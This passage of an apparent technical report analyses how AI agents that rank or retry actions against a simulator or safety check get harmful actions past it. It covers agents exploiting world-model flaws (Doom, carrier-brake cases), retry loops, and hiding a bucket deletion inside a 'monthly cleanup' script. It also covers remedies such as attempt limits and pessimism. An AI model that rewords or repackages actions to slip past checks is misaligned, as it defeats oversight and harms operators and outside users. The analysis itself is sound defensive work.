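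The penalty still left about a quarter of the Wall problems unsolved. On Reacher, where a simulated arm responds to its joint torques in a more complicated way than a sum can capture, it raised success only from 37% to 41%. Where plans seldom turned adversarial, the penalty sometimes lowered success, from 67% to 52% on a block-pushing task with JEPA-WM and from 100% to 92% on a maze task with DINO-WM. Tian and colleagues sensibly advise developers to measure the adversarial rate first and add the check only where that rate is high.

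The check also can't reveal what the simulator omits. If an agent plans to delete a bucket and the simulator predicts that the bucket disappears, the prediction agrees with the action even if the simulator doesn't model the bucket's outside users.

### A learned Doom and an overflowing brake

Ha and Schmidhuber described a similar failure much earlier, in *World Models* (2018). They trained a model to imitate a scene from the video game Doom in which the player has to dodge fireballs thrown by monsters, then trained an agent entirely inside the imitation. In early experiments, the agent found a way of moving that stopped the monsters from firing or made fireballs vanish as they formed. Moving that way has no such effect in the real game. The agent had access to the model's internal state, which made the model's flaws easier to find.

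A setting called temperature controls how random the model's predictions are. Ha and Schmidhuber trained agents at five temperatures and measured how many time steps they survived on average, up to a maximum of 2,100:

| Temperature | Survival in the learned game | Survival in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
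| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

An agent that moved at random survived 210 steps in the real game, so the two agents with nearly perfect simulated scores had learned nothing useful. The agent that did best in the real game had a mediocre score in simulation. More randomness in the learned game made its flaws harder to exploit, but too much made it too hard to learn from.

At least part of the gap at the lowest temperature, 0.10, arose because the simulator left out the danger. Ha and Schmidhuber explain that the monsters never fired at this setting, whatever the agent did, so any agent would have scored well. The vanishing fireballs are the better example of exploitation, because there the simulator included the danger and the agent found a way to remove it.

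A hand-written simulator can have the same weakness. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes a 1997 experiment in which Robert Feldt used simulated evolution to design software for stopping aircraft on a carrier deck. The aircraft hooks a cable, and the software controls the braking pressure on two drums. A good solution stops the aircraft with little stress on the machinery and the pilot.

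Feldt expected a long search, but nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once. They created forces too large for the computer to store as numbers. The values rolled over to zero, so the simulator sometimes recorded no stress. Feldt found the fault because he distrusted results that came so easily. The case is close to a simulation check as this report uses the term, because the score measured physical harm and the most violent braking scored best.

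Stories like these don't show how often such failures happen. Lehman and colleagues picked surprising cases from 90 submissions. Tian and colleagues' measurements are better evidence of frequency, at least for the models they tested.

### From task cost to safety

Most of the figures above measure failure at a task. An adversarial plan on Wall leaves the agent in the wrong room, and one on Cube drops the cube in the wrong place. Those experiments did not measure harm, so a 52% adversarial rate does not mean that 52% of plans are dangerous. The Doom scores do measure survival, but only the survival of an agent in a game.

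A few experiments measured something closer to safety. Boney and colleagues used a model trained on about half a million steps of data to plan the operation of a simulated chemical reactor. The optimised plan was meant to raise production while holding the pressure near a target, but when they applied it to the simulated reactor, the pressure went past its safety limit.

Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, studied filters that use a world model to block a robot's unsafe actions and substitute safer ones. In one illustration, the training data contained no examples of a car entering a dangerous area, and the model predicted that a car there would jump back to safety. In a simulated task where a robot pulled the middle block from a stack of three, an ordinary filter reduced failures from 41% of runs to 30%.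 A pessimistic version, which treats unfamiliar predictions as dangerous, reduced them to 20%.

Checking for unfamiliar situations can still miss a model's errors, however. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) placed a slippery patch in a simulated car's path, where the car moved 1.5 times as fast as in training. Several versions of the model still made similar predictions, all of them wrong. The existing filters in the comparison reacted too late, and the car hit an obstacle.

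Identical commands with different hidden effects can also be a problem for robot safety filters. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) explains that a safe situation and an unsafe one can have the same latent state, in which case the filter has to refuse both or accept both.

None of these experiments involved a language-model agent choosing between a few commands. An agent that compares four proposals searches far less than a planner that generates 9,000, and should find fewer of its simulator's errors. The greater risk comes from training an agent against a simulator, because training repeats the search many times. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) retells the Doom case and warns that the model's blind spots then in effect become laws of physics for the agent.

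The test that Tian and colleagues used would also work for risk scores. A developer could save the agent's preferred action at several points in its search and run each one in a disposable copy of the environment. About 50 tasks were enough to tell whether most of the planners in their study needed repair, but detecting a rare harm would take many more. If the actions saved later in the search have lower risk scores but do more damage, the developer should shorten the search or repair the simulator before trusting a passed check.

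## Retrying until an action passes the check

The planners in the previous section generate thousands of candidates and rank them. Many agents built on language models use a simpler loop, as in SafePred. If the check blocks an action, the agent revises it and tries again, and it runs the first version that passes. This design is sensible because a block often comes with a reason, which a good agent can use to find a safer way to do the job. But the loop also gives a harmful action several chances to pass.

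### The first acceptable score

The loop stops at the first score below the threshold instead of searching for the lowest one. Accepting the first option that is good enough is called satisficing. In *The Satisficer's Curse*, Marks (2013) named the bias that results, a systematic overvaluation that occurs whenever someone chooses an uncertain prospect because its estimate exceeds a threshold. Marks considers it a more general form of the optimizer's curse and the winner's curse. For risk, where a lower score is better, the bias is reversed, so the chosen action's score tends to be too low, as with the filters described earlier.

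In the earlier example of ten unfamiliar buckets with a 3% threshold, an agent that proposes one bucket after another is as likely to delete one within ten attempts (82%) as an agent that ranks all ten and submits the one with the lowest score. When an agent ranks its options, the lowest score keeps falling as it adds candidates, and an implausibly low score might make a reviewer suspicious. But when an agent retries, the score of the bucket it deletes averages 1.4% whether that bucket was the first it tried or the tenth, so a reviewer can't tell from the logged score how many attempts came before it.

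### Ten tries at a 5% miss rate

Suppose that every proposal is harmful and that the check misses each one with probability m, independently of the others. The check blocks all n attempts with probability (1 − m)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one passes is:

1 − (1 − m)ⁿ

With a miss rate of 5%, ten tries give a 40% chance that a harmful action passes, and twenty give 64%. A miss rate of 17%, which Anthropic measured for auto mode in March, would give 61% after only five tries. (Anthropic didn't measure it on revised proposals, so this is only an illustration.)

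It is doubtful that the attempts are independent, because every version of a proposal may share the feature that the check gets wrong. If each version deletes the same bucket and the simulator has no record of the bucket's outside users, the first version passes and the agent never retries. Suppose this happens in 5% of tasks, and the check rejects every version in the other 95%. The loop then ends in harm in 5% of tasks, however many attempts the agent is allowed.

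At the opposite extreme, an agent could attempt a task in twenty harmful ways, and the check misses exactly one of them. An agent that tries all twenty is certain to find it. The chance of a miss in n tries is then n × m, the highest possible for any pattern of errors with the same miss rate.

| Attempts | Check misses every version or none | Independent misses | Misses never overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
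| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 3 | 5% | 14% | 15% |
| 10 | 5% | 40% | 50% |
| 20 | 5% | 64% | 100% |
| 50 | 5% | 92% | 100% |

A published miss rate of 5% is compatible with every column, so it can't tell an operator what will happen after the first block.

Sometimes the agent can pass the check without changing the action. A language model used as a check can give different answers to the same question, so a rejected command may pass when the agent resubmits it. Developers can prevent this by storing each verdict and reusing it when the agent resubmits the same command in the same situation.

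### Revisions that remove the hazard and revisions that hide it

Suppose a check blocks the agent from deleting the installer bucket because other companies might depend on it. The agent could instead move the installers to cheaper storage, where they stay available under the same name. This saves less money than deletion but removes the hazard. Or the agent could put the deletion inside a script named "monthly cleanup" and ask to run that. The script would still delete the bucket, but a check that reads only the command would find no mention of a deletion.

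A log that records only the final verdict would show a pass in both cases. An agent can make the second kind of revision without intending to deceive, just by trying different actions until the check passes. In the kettle run described earlier, neither the mug nor the live power strip had changed between the blocked pour and the allowed one.

How much harm the loop causes depends on how often a proposal is really harmless. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) derives the result for attempts that are independent and alike. Let s be the chance that an attempt passes, and b the chance that it is harmful and passes. The loop runs a harmful action on attempt j with probability (1 − s)ʲ⁻¹ × b, and adding this up over every possible j gives b/s. The average number of attempts is 1/s. Here are the results for a check with a 5% miss rate and no false alarms:

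| Share of proposals that are harmless | Chance of harm if the agent gives up after a block | Chance of harm if it retries until a pass | Average attempts until a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.5% | 4.8% | 1.9 |
| 10% | 4.5% | 31% | 6.9 |
| 1% | 5.0% | 83% | 17 |
| None | 5.0% | 100% | 20 |

The ratio b/s is also the risk after a pass that Bayes' rule gives for a single proposal. So if each attempt is like the last, retrying leaves that risk unchanged but lets the agent get a pass more often. An agent that gives up after a block does no harm in the tasks where the check worked, whereas a persistent agent keeps trying until it gets a pass in those tasks too.

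Limiting the number of attempts greatly reduces the chance of harm when harmless proposals are rare. According to *Odds Law* (2026), the chance that anything passes within T rounds is 1 − (1 − s)ᵀ, where s is the chance that a proposal passes in a single round. If 1% of proposals are harmless, a limit of three attempts would cut the chance of harm from 83% to 14%. The agent would leave most of these tasks unfinished, which is the right outcome when it has almost no harmless way to do them.

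### Why a guarantee for each action doesn't cover the loop

Certifying a check, for example by proving that it passes any given harmful action at most 5% of the time, doesn't solve the problem, because an agent that keeps submitting actions has more chances to get a harmful one through. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026) call this selection inflation in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* and stress that it requires no adversarial intent. In their example, every available action is unsafe. The check takes a separate noisy measurement for each action and wrongly admits the action 5% of the time, so it meets its guarantee exactly. The agent submits the actions in turn and runs the first one admitted. It runs an unsafe action 40% of the time if there are ten to try, and 92% of the time if there are fifty.

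The guarantee covers an action chosen before the check measures it. The retry loop chooses an action because it measured well, so the guarantee doesn't apply. For a guarantee to cover the loop, a developer has to limit the chance that even one of the actions the check would pass is unsafe.

Wan and colleagues propose a guarantee called setwise soundness. The verifier uses its own information about the system to work out a set of permitted actions, and with high probability none of them is unsafe. They prove that the highest probability with which any agent can get an unsafe action through is the probability that the set contains one. This holds even for an agent that knows the true state of the system and wants to cause harm, so such an agent gains nothing by retrying.

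For the storage task, the verifier might allow deletion only of buckets that the agent created during the job and never shared. The agent could then reword its request any number of times and still not be allowed to delete the installer bucket.

The agent must also have no other way to act. If it proposes something outside the set, a separately certified fallback takes over, which for a cloud agent might mean making no changes. Wan and colleagues also recommend that the verifier derive the set by a deterministic calculation. The chance of a safety violation over the whole run is then at most Γ + η, where Γ is the chance that the system's true state ever falls outside the verifier's estimated range, and η is the chance that the safety case for the fallback and the permitted actions fails. Neither term depends on the agent, so a developer could replace the agent's model without repeating the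 safety argument.

This is the right kind of guarantee, but it will be hard to obtain for many agents. The paper takes the definition of a safe action as given and offers proofs but no experiments. The harmless commands among everything an agent could type into a shell are harder to list than the permitted buckets, so the approach suits agents with a few narrow tools better than general coding agents.

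It also cannot make up for missing information. Suppose the company's records look the same whether or not an outside firm uses the bucket. A second theorem in the paper implies that a verifier that permits the deletion in 90% of the cases where it is harmless must also permit it in at least 90% of the cases where it is harmful. In general, the probability of permitting an unsafe action, the probability of refusing a safe one, and a measure of how well the observations distinguish the two situations must add up to at least 1. The verifier can still permit an action that is safe in both situations, such as moving the files to cheaper storage.

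### Evidence from programs and mathematics

The measurements of retrying below come from research on answer verifiers, which accept or reject a model's solution to a problem. An accepted wrong answer, which researchers in this field call a false positive, is a miss in this report's terms. The percentages don't apply directly to agents' actions, because a wrong answer to a mathematics problem harms nobody, but the process of retrying until an attempt passes is the same.

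*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) examined the idea, popular at the time, that a weak model could match a strong one by writing programs until one passed the unit tests. Unit tests run a program on sample inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. The researchers used the benchmarks' original tests to decide which programs to accept, and a much larger set to find which accepted programs were wrong. One program was supposed to select the positive numbers in a list but wrongly turned decimals into whole numbers. It passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers.

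Extra attempts produced more accepted programs but did not make an accepted program more likely to be correct. Many weak models therefore could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o, even with unlimited tries. Stroebl and colleagues then assigned a penalty to each incorrect program that was accepted. When the penalty was four times the value of a correct program, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models they compared, even though the attempts themselves carried no penalty. When the penalty was high enough, the best choice was not to try at all. The models are old now, but the harm from an agent's destructive commands can easily be far more than four times the value of finishing the task.

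*Mining or Synthesis?* (Rao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports results that can be used to check the formula for independent attempts. The study replaced the correct answer with "0" in a fifth of its training problems. On those problems the verifier would accept only the planted answer, so nearly every answer it accepted was wrong, as in the calculation where every proposal is harmful. The model matched the planted answer 4.3% of the time with two attempts per problem and 28.1% of the time with sixteen. Starting from the 4.3% rate, the formula predicts about 30% for sixteen attempts, which is close to the observed rate.

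The formula does badly when problems differ a lot in difficulty. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved a set of 128 mathematics problems 27% of the time on average. If all the problems were equally hard, it would solve 96% of them at least once in ten tries. Its measured success rates on the individual problems imply only 61%, because it almost never solved 44 of them. These figures count correct answers, but the same problem can arise with a check's misses. If a check nearly always misses some kinds of harm and almost never misses others, using its average miss rate in the formula will overstate the effect of retrying.

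### Why a late pass deserves less trust

Stroebl and colleagues also found that the share of accepted programs that were wrong rose with the number of attempts, even though each attempt was a fresh draw from the same model. This happened because tasks differ in difficulty. The model solved the easy ones within a few attempts, so those still open after many attempts were mostly hard, and an accepted answer to a hard task is more likely to be wrong.

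The same thing can happen with harmful actions. Suppose 95% of an agent's tasks are ordinary, and 10% of the actions it proposes for them are harmful. In the other 5%, every action it can think of is harmful. The check misses 5% of harmful actions and wrongly rejects 5% of safe ones, and its errors are independent.

| Attempt that passed | Share of all tasks | Chance that the action is harmful |
|---|---|---|
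| 1st | 82% | 0.9% |
| 2nd | 12% | 2.6% |
| 3rd | 1.8% | 13% |
| 4th | 0.4% | 49% |
| 5th | 0.2% | 87% |
| 6th | 0.2% | 98% |

The check is equally good in every row. But only about one ordinary task in 360 produces three consecutive blocks, so a task that does probably has no harmless solution available to the agent. If the agent retried until something passed, it would cause harm in 5.6% of all tasks. A limit of three attempts reduces this to 1.3%, and the agent still completes 99.7% of the tasks it would otherwise have completed harmlessly. The numbers are invented, but they show that a low limit can prevent harm with little loss of useful work.

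Rao and colleagues prove a general version for answer verifiers. They assume that every correct answer passes, that the miss rate m is the same for all problems, and that the model's success rate on a problem is equally likely to be anything from 0% to 100%. The chance that an answer is wrong then always rises with the number of attempts it took to get one accepted. Working through their integral for an answer that first passes on attempt n gives a simple formula:

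P(wrong | first pass on attempt n) = nm / (1 + nm)

The odds of an error are the miss rate multiplied by the number of attempts. With a 5% miss rate, the chance of an error is about 5% on the first attempt, 33% on the tenth and 50% on the twentieth. These estimates are too pessimistic for most agents, because the assumption about success rates implies that half of all proposals are wrong.

Human experts also re-examined answers that the verifier had accepted. They judged 28% of these answers wrong on problems that needed two attempts to produce both an accepted and a rejected answer, 35% on problems that needed three or four, and 49% on problems that needed five to eight. With a miss rate of 16%, the formula gives about 24%, 36% and 51%. These are close to the experts' figures, but three figures are a weak test. Two language models also judged the answers and found far fewer errors. On the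 problems that needed five to eight attempts, they judged 24.4% and 12.6% of the answers wrong. An operator who wants to know how many late passes are harmful should therefore not leave the audit to another model.

A late pass isn't always suspicious. If the check makes the same error on every version of a proposal, harmful tasks pass on the first attempt or never, so the later passes come from ordinary tasks. An agent can also make its proposal safer between attempts, for example by making a backup after the check blocks a database change for lacking one. To judge a late pass, a reviewer needs to know what changed between attempts as well as how many were blocked.

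### Recording the attempts with the pass

The number of rejected attempts is evidence about the action that finally ran, and collecting it takes almost no effort. A record of only "passed" leaves out important context if the action passed on the sixth attempt, after five blocks for deleting shared data. A useful record would include each blocked proposal, the reason for the block, and how the agent changed the proposal in response, so that a reviewer can investigate whether the hazard that caused the block is still there.

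The count of attempts should be tied to the goal and the things the agent wants to change. If it restarts with each conversation, an agent that opens a new session or hands the job to a second agent will appear to pass on its first attempt. The count should also include versions the agent tested without intending to run them, because each test is another chance to find something the check misses.

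An operator can find out whether late passes are riskier in its own system. It could group past actions by how many blocks preceded them, have people investigate a sample from each group, and cap attempts at the point where the share of harmful actions starts to rise. Late passes are rare, so the operator should investigate a much larger fraction of them than of first-attempt passes.

Developers should measure a check's miss rate on mistakes the agent actually makes. Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, points out that the answer a retry loop returns is "by construction a survivor" of the check, and that a verifier can be excellent at catching random errors yet miss many of the errors its own generator tends to produce. Changing the model can therefore change the miss rate even if the check stays the same. When Iyengar compared 17 models on the same programming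 tests, the tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those by GPT-4o, a stronger model that made fewer mistakes. A developer who upgrades an agent should measure the miss rate again before relying on the old limit on attempts.

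## Correcting for selection with pessimism, shrinkage and fresh validation

Shorter searches and limits on retrying reduce selection, but an agent that compares actions at all will still tend to choose one whose risk the simulator underestimates. There are three main ways to correct for this. Shrinkage moves a noisy score towards the average for similar actions. Pessimism ranks actions by a cautious bound on their risk. Fresh validation tests the chosen action again, using evidence that wasn't used to choose it.

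In the earlier example, an agent could move files to cheaper storage, with a true risk of 2% and a typical score error of 0.5 percentage points. Or it could delete one of ten unfamiliar buckets, each with a true risk of 6% and a typical error of 3 points. The lowest deletion score averaged 1.4%, so a deletion usually looked safer than the move. Here is what each remedy does to the two figures:

| | Lowest-scoring deletion | Moving the files |
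|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 1.4% | 2.0% |
| Score after shrinkage | 5.5% | 2.0% |
| Cautious bound | 6.3% | 2.8% |
| Average score in a fresh test | 6.0% | 2.0% |

With any of the three remedies, the agent would normally move the files. But each one fails without something the score doesn't provide.

### Shrinkage needs a sound reference class

Smith and Winkler's advice was to combine each estimate with a prior. If true risks and errors are both normally distributed, this takes a simple form:

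adjusted risk = class average + w × (score − class average)

w = variance of true risks / (variance of true risks + variance of errors)

The class is a group of similar actions, and w is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences in risk. If the errors are tiny, w is close to 1 and the adjustment hardly changes the score. As the errors grow relative to the real differences, w falls toward 0 and the adjusted risk approaches the class average.

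Suppose the true risks of the deletions vary around 6% with a standard deviation of 1 point. (In the original example they were all exactly 6%, which would make w zero.) The errors have a standard deviation of 3 points, so w is 1/(1 + 9), or 0.1. This shrinks a score of 1.4% to 6 + 0.1 × (1.4 − 6), or about 5.5%. Even a score of zero would become 5.4%, so no result from this simulator could make a deletion look safer than moving the files. The company would do better to skip the ten simulations and find out who uses the buckets.

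A reader's comment under *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, a blog post that explains Smith and Winkler's remedy, gives a similar example with boxes of coins. One box is correctly labeled 50. Each of the other nine has a label that is off by the difference between two rolls of a 20-sided die. The highest of these labels is 60, but all nine boxes hold 45 coins, so the box labeled 50 is the best choice. Other readers objected that nobody had told them the nine boxes were alike, which raises Ben-Haim's question of where the prior comes from.

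The variance of the scores is roughly the variance of the true values plus the variance of the errors, so subtracting the error variance gives an estimate of the true variance. The nine scores average 48.6 and have a variance of 71.5, of which the dice account for 66.5. That leaves 5, so w is 5/71.5, or about 0.07. The box marked 60 then gets an adjusted value of 49.4, just below the certain 50.

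This estimate is rough when there are few scores. For the ten buckets it should average 1, but chance could plausibly make it anything from 0 to 10. A score of 1.4% could therefore become anything from 3.6% to 6%. The method also can't detect an error that lowers all ten scores together, because that doesn't affect how much they vary.

A badly chosen class does more damage. Suppose most of the company's records concern deletions of its own temporary files, which had an average risk of 0.5%. If the developer uses these as the class and keeps w at 0.1, the score of 1.4% becomes 0.6%. Even an accurate score of 6% would become about 1%, so the agent would delete a bucket with more confidence than if nobody had corrected the scores. The cases in the class have to share the feature that makes the action dangerous, which here is the possibility of outside users.

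### Pessimism needs honest error estimates

Pessimism doesn't require a class average. The agent adds a margin for error to each score and chooses the action with the lowest total:

cautious bound = score + 1.645 × standard error

The standard error is the typical size of the score's error. If errors are normally distributed, the true risk of an action picked in advance will be below this bound 95% of the time. The lowest-scoring deletion has an average bound of 1.4 + 1.645 × 3, or 6.3%, against 2.8% for moving the files. Risk scores can't be negative, so no deletion has a bound below 4.9%. The agent therefore moves the files almost every time, and its average risk falls from 4.5% to 2%.

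The 95% bound fails more than 5% of the time when the agent picks the lowest of ten scores. The chance that at least one of the ten deletions has a true risk above its bound is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%. Whenever that happens in this example, the lowest-scoring deletion is one of those above its bound, because all ten are equally risky and equally noisy. To cover the chosen deletion 95% of the time, the developer would have to replace 1.645 with about 2.58, which raises the average bound to 9.1%.

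If the standard error is wrong, the margin is wrong too. For example, if the simulator gave every action a standard error of 0.5 points, the lowest-scoring deletion would have a bound of 2.2%, and the agent would choose it. Developers often estimate the error from how much the outputs of several versions of a model differ, but versions with the same gap in their training data can give the same wrong answer, as they did in Cao and Bansal's test with the slippery patch.

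Two methods from 2020 applied pessimism to offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns only from recordings and so can't discover by trial that its world model is wrong. MOPO subtracts a penalty from the predicted reward of each step, in proportion to the model's estimated uncertainty. MOReL divides situations into known and unknown according to how much several models disagree, and ends the simulated run with a heavy penalty if the agent enters an unknown one. An agent trained with MOPO can still accept some uncertainty for a large enough reward, whereas MOReL comes closer to forbidding unknown situations.

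### Pessimism in best-of-N sampling

More recent experiments have applied pessimism to language models' answers. In best-of-N sampling, a model writes N answers to a question, a second model called a reward model scores them, and the system returns the highest-scoring one. High scores are good here, so the danger is returning an answer that the reward model overrates.

In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) prove that best-of-N can get worse as N grows. Their upper bound on how far the returned answer falls short of a good one has two parts. The first shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/N, because a larger sample is more likely to include a good answer. The second grows with √N × ε, where ε is the reward model's typical error on ordinary answers, so going from 16 answers to 1,600 multiplies it by ten. They also construct cases where the actual shortfall is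 nearly as large as the second part.

Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, doesn't always return the top answer:

1. Sample N answers and score them.
2. Give each answer the weight (score − λ)/β, or zero if that is negative. Choose the cutoff λ so that the weights average 1.
3. Go through the answers and accept each with a probability proportional to its weight. Return the first one accepted.

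β controls how cautious the method is. Suppose four answers score 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 1.0, and β is 0.2. The cutoff is 0.4 and the weights are 0, 0, 1 and 3, so the method returns the top answer 75% of the time and the second-best 25% of the time. If β is 0.4, it returns the top answer 53% of the time.

The weight also limits how much more likely the method can make an answer than it was under the original model. A very rare answer with a greatly inflated score therefore stays rare, however many answers the system samples. The bound that Huang and colleagues prove for this method has no term that grows with N.

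The tests of InferenceTimePessimism used mathematics and chemistry questions, four reward models and 8,192 answers per question. On school mathematics with the smallest reward model, best-of-N made the model Phi-3-Mini 5.6% less accurate than when it answered once, while InferenceTimePessimism left it about as accurate (0.9% better). With the largest reward model, best-of-N improved accuracy by 13.1% and InferenceTimePessimism by 12.4%. Over twelve combinations of task and reward model, InferenceTimePessimism had the higher average in eight and was less than one point lower in the other four. Many of these differences were not statistically significant. The figures also use the best value of β for each case, which favours InferenceTimePessimism a little because picking the best of several noisy results is itself selection.

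Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, call this method too conservative because it penalises all unusual answers equally, including the good ones. (Block worked on both papers.) Their method, "caution", estimates the uncertainty of each answer separately. They train a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal features on ordinary answers. The network makes larger errors on answers unlike those it was trained on, so the system subtracts a multiple of the error from each answer's reward score, then picks the answer with the highest result.

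They used the model Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and up to 512 answers per question. The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly at the best N and at 512:

| Task | Reward score alone | Reward score with caution | Caution alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 79.3, then 71.5 | 82.6, then 81.1 | 81.3, then 80.3 |
| Harder mathematics (MATH-500) | 11.5, then 8.5 | 12.3, then 10.1 | 13.6, then 11.9 |
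| Mixed reasoning (BigBench-Hard) | 17.3, then 1.7 | 18.5, then 11.0 | 22.9, then 22.1 |

Penalizing uncertainty prevented most of the loss on school mathematics. The paper claims that accuracy rose steadily with N, but its table shows a drop of 1.5 points from the peak. On the two harder tasks, the system did best when it ignored the reward score and chose the most familiar-looking answer. The reward scores led to worse choices on those tasks, and the uncertainty penalty only partly made up for this.

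An agent that chose actions this way could miss a harmful action that looks familiar. In one of the paper's examples, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it to 996th, probably because the answer lacked the usual format. But the command that deletes the installer bucket looks like thousands of harmless deletions, so a penalty based on the novelty of the command would be close to zero. Neither paper tested harmful actions, so the results show only that pessimism can limit the damage from selecting on a faulty score.

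### Fresh validation needs independent evidence

Suppose a second test, with errors independent of the first, scores the deletion that had the lowest score on the first test. The agent chose that deletion partly because its first score was too low by chance. The second score doesn't share that error, so it averages 6%. With a blocking threshold of 3%, the second test would pass 16% of deletions chosen this way, while the first would pass 82%.

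The company should not average the two scores, because the result, 3.7%, would still contain half of the first score's bias. It should also decide in advance how many candidates may go to validation, ideally one. If the agent could validate the ten deletions in turn until one passed, the chance of one passing would again be 82%.

Running the same simulator again is often a poor second test. Suppose a third of the variance in the errors changes randomly from run to run, while the rest is fixed because the simulator lacks certain facts. Reruns of the chosen deletion would average 2.9%, no matter how many there were. Averaging them removes the random part of the error but leaves the fixed part, which also influenced which deletion the agent chose.

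Bastani and colleagues use a simple mathematical case to prove that a second model can share the first one's bias. The case can be restated as a decision about deleting files. An agent has to decide what share of a bucket's files to delete. The benefit rises in proportion to the share until 99% of the files are gone, then falls steeply to zero, because customers need the last 1%. The developer has unlimited, noise-free past data covering every share equally.

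The developer uses least squares to fit a straight line that starts at zero. The line fits the past data very well, with a mean squared error of about 0.003. But it keeps rising up to a share of 100%, where it predicts a benefit of 0.995 out of a possible 1. The agent therefore deletes everything, and the real benefit is zero.

Now suppose the developer splits the data in half, then chooses the action with one half and evaluates it with the other. Both halves produce the same line, so the evaluation again predicts 0.995. Splitting the data protects against chance errors, but this error comes from fitting a straight line to a curved relationship. The developer needed to look at the real outcomes of deleting nearly everything. The data included some, but too few to affect the fit.

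Bastani and colleagues found the same weakness in their refugee simulation, where no placement policy could do any good. They evaluated the proposed placements with 250 models, each trained on a resampled version of the data. The false gains were as large as before with LASSO models, and smaller but still large with gradient-boosted trees. Honest random forests removed most of the false gain here but made sizeable errors in other versions of the simulation.

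They also tried a method that uses no model predictions and counts only refugees whose actual city happened to match the proposed one. On average it gave the right answer, but with 43 cities there were so few matches that individual estimates varied too widely to be useful. Developers who check a simulator against real events may face the same choice between the simulator's precise but possibly biased estimate and an unbiased estimate from real events with a wide margin of error.

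The real outcome of an irreversible action arrives too late, but a reversible trial can sometimes stand in for it. The company could block outside access to the bucket for a month and restore it if anyone complains. This would reveal a customer who downloads an installer every week, but would have only about a one in twelve chance of revealing one who downloads it once a year. Checking a full year of access logs or asking the engineer who set up the bucket would be better.

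### What happened in self-improvement loops

The closest thing to a combined test of all these remedies comes from systems that rewrite their own instructions. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026), Qwen models wrote four new versions of their instructions in each of up to 20 rounds. The loop scored each version on a small set of questions and kept the best one if it beat the current version. Hu and Tang also measured accuracy on 600 questions that the loop never used.

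After the first round, only 4% to 39% of the rewrites were real improvements, but the loops' own scores kept suggesting progress. With a reused set of 16 questions, the final score was 13 to 20 points higher than the accuracy on unseen questions. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points. On a task of sorting bank customers' queries, the scores of the loops with 16 questions rose by 12.5 points while their real accuracy fell by 0.6 points, a drop small enough to be chance.

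Shrinkage worked well within a single round. Hu and Tang estimated w from the loop's own records, using the same subtraction as in the coin example. With 16 questions, the winning rewrite's measured advantage over the others in its round was 5 points too high on average, and shrinkage reduced this error to 0.6 points. Over whole runs, shrinkage also removed most of the average overstatement, but the reported gain in a particular setting could still be 8.5 points too low or 5.8 points too high. Part of the error affected all four rewrites equally, so it doesn't show up in the differences between them.

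A loop could also demand more than a small improvement before it changes anything. If errors are independent, the best threshold for a single round is:

minimum measured gain = −μ × e² / s²

Here μ is the average true effect of a rewrite, s is the standard deviation of the true effects, and e is the standard deviation of the errors. This is the shrinkage formula rearranged to find the measured gain at which the adjusted gain is zero. Suppose rewrites lower accuracy by 5 points on average, s is 4 points, and e is 8 points, which is realistic for 16 questions. The loop should reject any rewrite with a measured gain below 20 points.

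In complete runs, however, stricter rules did no better than keeping any rewrite that scored higher. A rule based on this kind of calculation ended 2.1 points lower in accuracy. Another rule, which chose a rewrite on half of the questions and confirmed it on the other half, ended 1.6 points lower. Neither difference was statistically significant across the pooled settings. A conventional significance test did much worse on a question-sorting task, losing 7.4 points with the smaller model and 12.3 with the larger.

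Hu and Tang suggest that reusing the same questions may already make the simple rule cautious. The current version owes part of its score to luck on those questions, so a new version has to beat an inflated score. They didn't isolate this mechanism. Drawing fresh questions in every round didn't improve the final result, but they tested this in only one setting, with three runs.

The most useful remedy was a separate audit, in which Hu and Tang scored the starting version and a late version on 64 questions not used for selection. This took 128 evaluations, a tenth of the budget of a loop using 16 questions. The audit removed the average bias from the reported gain and cut the typical error from 15.5 points to 5.7. That error is still about as large as a typical gain, so a developer who wants to detect small improvements would need a few hundred audit questions.

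The audit made the report more accurate but did not make the loop choose better rewrites. A more accurate estimate is more useful when an agent is about to act, because it can arrive in time to stop the action. The experiments also measured accuracy, and a developer can restore an old set of instructions without losing anything. A rule that lowers accuracy by two points might still be worth using if it also prevented a few irreversible deletions.

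### The cost of caution, and an order for the remedies

A pessimistic agent will also reject some good actions. Suppose one of the ten buckets really is abandoned, so deleting it has a true risk of 0.1%, and the simulator estimates that risk correctly. The upper bound is still 0.1 + 1.645 × 3, or 5.0%, so the agent moves the files and the company keeps paying for an unused bucket. The standard error would have to fall from 3 points to about 1.6 for the deletion's bound to match that of moving the files. An agent that always avoids unfamiliar actions never gathers the evidence it needs to estimate their risk more precisely.

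One way round this, recommended by a reader of *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, is to put the most effort into trying to disprove the option that looks best, then penalise any remaining uncertainty when making the final choice. In the bucket example, the agent would spend its time looking for users of the most promising bucket, where a good result could change the decision.

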